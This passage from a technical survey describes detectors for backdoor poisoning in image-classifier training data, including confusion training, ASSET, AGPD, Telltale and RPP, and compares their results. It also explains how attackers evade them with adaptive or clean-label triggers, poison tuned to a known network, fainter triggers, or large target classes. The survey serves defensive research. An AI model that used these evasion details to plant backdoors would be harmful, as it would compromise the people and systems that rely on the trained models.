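3. Continue training on two batches at a time. One contains suspect pictures with their given labels, and the other contains trusted pictures with wrong labels, drawn at random again at every step so that the network cannot memorise them.
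4. Give the mislabelled batch more weight, using the loss ℓ = (ℓ_suspect + (λ−1)ℓ_mislabelled)/λ.
5. Drop the suspect pictures with the highest loss and repeat the training on the rest, in which the poison is now more concentrated.
6. Within the likely target classes, flag every picture whose given label the final network still predicts.

The wrong labels contradict what the network has learned about cats and aeroplanes, but not the rule that links the trigger to the target class, because no trusted picture carries the trigger. The final network therefore misclassifies most clean pictures but still gives poisoned ones their false label. A network that guessed at random would match about 10% of CIFAR-10's labels, which could mean some 5,000 false alarms. Step 3 pushes the match rate below chance by never assigning the correct label.

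With 2,000 trusted images, confusion training caught at least 96.0% of the poisoned images in each of 11 attacks on CIFAR-10 and flagged at most 3.5% of the clean ones. After retraining, no trigger worked more than 3.7% of the time. The attacks included adaptive blend and adaptive patch, which some of the researchers behind confusion training had designed. On ImageNet, with 1% of the images poisoned, confusion training caught at least 99.5% of the poisoned images in three attacks and flagged about 0.1% of the clean ones.

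These tests also suggest that the success of the adaptive attacks depends on which network the defender trains. SPECTRE caught 78% of the adaptive patch poison and 90% of the adaptive blend poison on CIFAR-10, compared with 0% and 7% in the tests described earlier. Network size may explain the difference, because Qi and colleagues show that the adaptive blend poison separates from clean data much more clearly in a network with 11.2 million weights than in one with 270,000. On GTSRB, SPECTRE still caught none of the poison from either attack.

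Confusion training needs a fairly large trusted set. With 250 trusted pictures, it flagged up to 21% of the clean data, although accuracy after retraining stayed above 91%. It was stable on two network designs but often failed on two others. It also depends on the network being able to learn the trigger without the ordinary features of the picture. When the trigger was a rotation of the whole image, it caught 83.6% of the poison, and the rotation then worked 7.2% of the time. Qi and colleagues describe it as an empirical defence with no guarantee.

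### Opposing objectives

The detector that Pan and colleagues built, ASSET, trains a network with two objectives that cancel out on clean pictures but not on poisoned ones. The loss measures how uneven the network's k class scores f₁ to f_k are:

L = (1/k) Σ (f_i − f̄)²,

where f̄ is their average. Ten equal scores give a loss of 0, and one score of 10 with nine of 0 gives a loss of 9. The training repeats three steps:

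1. Adjust the weights to reduce L on a batch of trusted pictures, which makes the scores more even.
2. Select the pictures in a suspect batch that are most likely to be poisoned.
3. Adjust the weights to increase L on the selected pictures. (If the data have labels, ASSET increases the ordinary classification error instead.)

Step 1 offsets the effect of step 3 on clean pictures, so only poisoned pictures end up with a high loss. The selection in step 2 matters because most suspect pictures are clean. In a 5% patch attack, ASSET caught 39.0% of the poisoned pictures without the selection and 99.5% with it. ASSET selects pictures by training a very small network, on the outputs of an ordinary backdoored network, to label trusted pictures 0 and suspect pictures 1. Clean pictures appear under both labels, so the small network gives them uncertain scores, whereas poisoned pictures appear only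 under 1.

To set the final threshold, ASSET sets aside the half of the dataset with the highest loss, fits a Gaussian to the rest, and flags images that are very unlikely under that Gaussian. It therefore assumes that at most half of the whole training set is poisoned, but poisoned images can make up a large majority of one class.

Pan and colleagues justify the search for such a detector with a result from statistics. The lowest error any detector can achieve when distinguishing two distributions P₁ and P₂ is ½(1 − TV(P₁, P₂)), where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. They argue that clean pictures never contain the trigger, so the distance is 1 and a perfect detector exists. The result does not show how to find that detector, and their premise fails for a trigger such as a tennis ball, which also occurs in clean pictures.

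### What 56 attack settings showed

Pan and colleagues compared ASSET with seven existing detectors in 56 attack settings. These covered training from scratch, fine-tuning a pretrained network, and self-supervised learning, in which the network learns from unlabelled pictures. The existing detectors' performance varied widely with the attack and the poisoning rate. Across seven attacks on networks trained from scratch, the 2018 spectral filter caught from 0% to 99.8% of the poisoned samples. Confusion training averaged 83.5%, and ASSET averaged 95.8% with a minimum of 90.7%.

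The hardest attack to detect was Narcissus, a clean-label attack that optimises its trigger to resemble the features of the target class. It needs only 25 poisoned images in CIFAR-10. No existing detector caught more than 12% of them, and confusion training caught none, because the mislabelled images it uses disrupt the features the trigger relies on. ASSET caught 92.0%, and the trigger's success rate fell from 99.7% to 9.7%.

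The table shows how many poisoned images remained after each detector filtered CIFAR-10 for a patch trigger. Pan and colleagues consider a detector to have failed if more than 30 remain, because that many can still give an attack success rate above 30%.

| Poisoning rate (pictures) | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE | Activation clustering | Confusion training | ASSET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% (25) | 25 | 23 | 22 | 1 | 0 |
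| 1% (500) | 37 | 23 | 416 | 0 | 17 |
| 5% (2,500) | 109 | 109 | 238 | 20 | 13 |
| 20% (10,000) | 817 | 170 | 1,086 | 16 | 7 |
| 50% (25,000) | 7,963 | 158 | 774 | 25,000 | 4 |

At a 50% poisoning rate, poison makes up more than 80% of the target class. SPECTRE, which had the same 1,000 trusted pictures as ASSET here, left far fewer poisoned pictures than the spectral filter, which uses no trusted pictures. The trusted baseline may have helped, but the comparison doesn't include false positives, and SPECTRE may have discarded most of the class. Confusion training missed all the poisoned pictures, possibly because its settings were tuned for low poisoning rates.

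Activation detectors did worse on networks that were not trained from scratch on labelled data. In the self-supervised tests, none of the existing detectors caught more than 26% of the poison on average. ASSET caught an average of 95.0% in those tests and 97.2% in the fine-tuning tests on CIFAR-10. Pan and colleagues found that poisoned and clean activations overlap more in a fine-tuned network, whose pretrained weights already encode useful features.

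ASSET is vulnerable to an attacker who knows the trusted images and the networks it uses. When such an attacker altered the poisoned images to give them a low loss, ASSET caught 60.6% of them in a patch attack, and the trigger still worked 58.3% of the time after retraining. The alterations had much less effect when the attacker assumed the wrong network design.

ASSET's results have also been hard to reproduce in other setups. Yuan and colleagues ran it on CIFAR-10 with a different variant of the same network family and 100 trusted pictures. It caught only 20.3% of the poisoned pictures on average, while flagging 34.6% of the clean ones. They suspect the change of network caused the drop. The smaller trusted set is a less likely cause, because ASSET caught 98.9% of the poisoned pictures in a patch attack with 100 trusted pictures in Pan and colleagues' own tests.

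### Gradients instead of activations

Yuan and colleagues' own detector, AGPD, uses the gradient of a class score with respect to the activations of a layer. This gradient shows which channels would raise the score if their values increased. Poisoned and clean pictures may have similar activations and still differ in their gradients, because the network reaches the same label from different features. The procedure is:

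1. Train a network on the suspect data. For each class, measure the angle between the gradient of every picture and that of one trusted picture.
2. Identify the target class, in which the angles are unusually spread out compared with other classes.
3. In that class, find the gradient that points furthest away from the trusted one. Give every picture the score s = (1 − cos θ_far) / ((1 − cos θ_far) + (1 − cos θ_trusted)), where the two angles are measured from the furthest gradient and the trusted one.
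4. Remove the pictures that score below 0.05, and repeat until the distribution of scores settles.

For example, a clean picture with a cosine similarity of 0.9 with the trusted gradient and −0.8 with the furthest one scores 1.8/1.9, or 0.95. A poisoned picture with similarities of −0.7 and 0.95 scores 0.05/1.75, or 0.03, and AGPD removes it.

AGPD caught an average of 96.7% of the poisoned images in 12 attacks on CIFAR-10 and 99.9% in eight attacks on Tiny ImageNet, with average false positive rates of 0.17% and 0.14%. In most of these attacks, poisoned images made up about half of the target class or more. Spectral scores can reverse at such fractions, and using a trusted image as the reference evidently avoids this. At a 0.5% poisoning rate, AGPD caught around 90% of the poisoned images in most attacks. It used ten trusted images per class, but one per class was enough to catch more than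 90% in many attacks.

Like SCAn's test, step 2 of AGPD normally relies on most classes being clean. When the attacker poisons every class, AGPD instead uses a fixed threshold for the spread of the angles, which worked against both such attacks that Yuan and colleagues tried. Their main experiments don't include an attacker who tries to match the gradients of clean pictures.

### How the loss changes during training

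*Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2025) presents Telltale, a detector that needs no trusted pictures. It is designed for companies that collect and sell training data. Telltale records the loss of every picture throughout training. The network learns the backdoor as a task separate from ordinary classification, so the losses of poisoned and clean pictures should change differently. The two sets of loss curves overlap heavily, but they separate better when transformed into frequencies. Telltale keeps only the part of each curve after training has converged, transforms it, clusters the results with DBSCAN, and treats the outliers as poison.

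Gao and colleagues report that Telltale caught at least 95.52% of the poison in every test and never flagged more than 0.61% of the clean data. The tests included the Narcissus attack, audio and text data, and a regression task. The conference slides for *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?* report that it caught 97.35% of the poison and flagged 0.31% of the clean data for a partial backdoor, whose trigger works only on images from one source class.

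In the same comparison, ASSET failed on partial backdoors and flagged an unacceptable share of clean datasets, while confusion training failed on Narcissus. The false alarms are plausible, because ASSET's selection step tends to pick out the most unusual images even when none are poisoned. In Yuan and colleagues' runs, ASSET caught only 7.7% of the poisoned images in one partial backdoor attack on CIFAR-10, which fits the failure on partial backdoors, but it also did badly on most other attacks.

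Telltale examines loss curves instead of activations, but it still takes its baseline from the suspect data. If most of a dataset were poisoned, the poison's curves could form the main cluster. *Protecting against Simultaneous Data Poisoning Attacks* (2025) presents BaDLoss, which also looks for unusual loss curves but takes its baseline from known clean examples that it tracks during training. BaDLoss is designed for datasets that contain several backdoors at once, where the paper reports that existing defences fail.

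### Stability under noise, and unequal classes

Most of these experiments use classes of equal size, but in real training sets some classes are often much larger than others. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RPP*, found that the same number of poisoned images plants a stronger backdoor when the target is a large class, and that existing detectors perform worse. In one set of CIFAR-10 tests, where the target class was 100 times the size of each other class, confusion training caught none of the poison in seven of ten attacks, and ASSET never caught more than 21.9%.

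Their detector, RPP (randomized probability perturbation), scores each picture by how much random noise changes the network's predictions:

ΔP(x) = average over noise ε of max_y |p_y(x) − p_y(x + ε)|,

where p_y is the probability the network gives to class y, and ε here is noise and not the pool fraction. Like STRIP, it relies on the trigger holding the prediction steady. If noise lowers the top probability of a clean picture from 0.9 to 0.4, its score is about 0.5, and if it lowers that of a poisoned picture from 0.99 to 0.97, its score is about 0.02. RPP therefore flags low scores.

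RPP sets its threshold using the scores of n trusted pictures and a chosen error rate α. With n = 100 and α = 5%, the threshold is the sixth-lowest trusted score, and RPP flags every picture that scores at or below it. If trusted and clean suspect pictures come from the same distribution, a new clean picture's score is equally likely to fall at any rank among the trusted scores. Lin and colleagues use this to bound the false positive rate at α + 1/(n+1), or about 6% here.

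The measured rates were often much higher, up to 31.2% in tests with α = 5%. Chance variation between sets of 100 trusted pictures could produce a rate of around 10%, but not 31%. One possible cause is that the network trained on the suspect pictures but not on the trusted ones. It may have memorised the clean suspect pictures, which would make its predictions for them unusually stable.

RPP also comes with a certificate, which states that it is guaranteed to detect a poisoned picture if the size of the trigger satisfies

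‖δ‖ ≥ σ(Φ⁻¹(p − ζ) − Φ⁻¹(p̄)).

Here σ is the strength of the noise, p is the probability of the target class with the trigger present, ζ is a limit on ΔP that Lin and colleagues estimate from the threshold, and p̄ is an upper limit on how often the noisy picture gets the target label without the trigger. With σ = 1, p = 0.99, ζ = 0.1 and p̄ = 0.2, the trigger's size must be at least 2.1. Size alone does not seem to guarantee detection, though. A large trigger that worked only when every pixel was exact would meet the condition, but noise would disable it and RPP would give it a high score.

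The experimental results are more persuasive. With the target class 100 times larger than the others, RPP caught 52% to 100% of the poisoned images across the ten attacks and flagged 3% to 25% of the clean images. An attacker can weaken it by using a fainter trigger and more poisoned images. Against a faint patch at a 10% poisoning rate, it caught 99.7% of the poisoned images when the classes were equal in size, but only 46.5% when one class was 200 times the size of the others.

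### Which parts of the premise remain

Activation detectors assume that poisoned samples are distinguishable, in the minority, and present in the pool. The table shows what remains of each assumption.

| Method | What must distinguish the poison | Must it be a minority? | Must it be present? | Trusted pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted mean and covariance | Position in activation space | No | Yes | Enough to estimate both |
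| Confusion training | A trigger the network can learn without clean features | At most half of the training set | Yes | 2,000 by default |
| ASSET | A difference that training can amplify | At most half of the training set | Yes | 1,000 by default, unlabelled |
| AGPD | Direction of the activation gradient | Not within a class, but most classes should be clean | Yes | 10 per class |
| Telltale | Change in loss during training | Yes | Yes | None |
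| RPP | Stable predictions under noise | No | Yes | 100 |

These detectors all still need the poison to be present, so none would find a batch-order or blind backdoor by searching the stored training set. The trusted mean and RPP score one picture at a time, so a defender could also use them to screen inputs. They would still miss architectural backdoors that change the results for other users' clean pictures.
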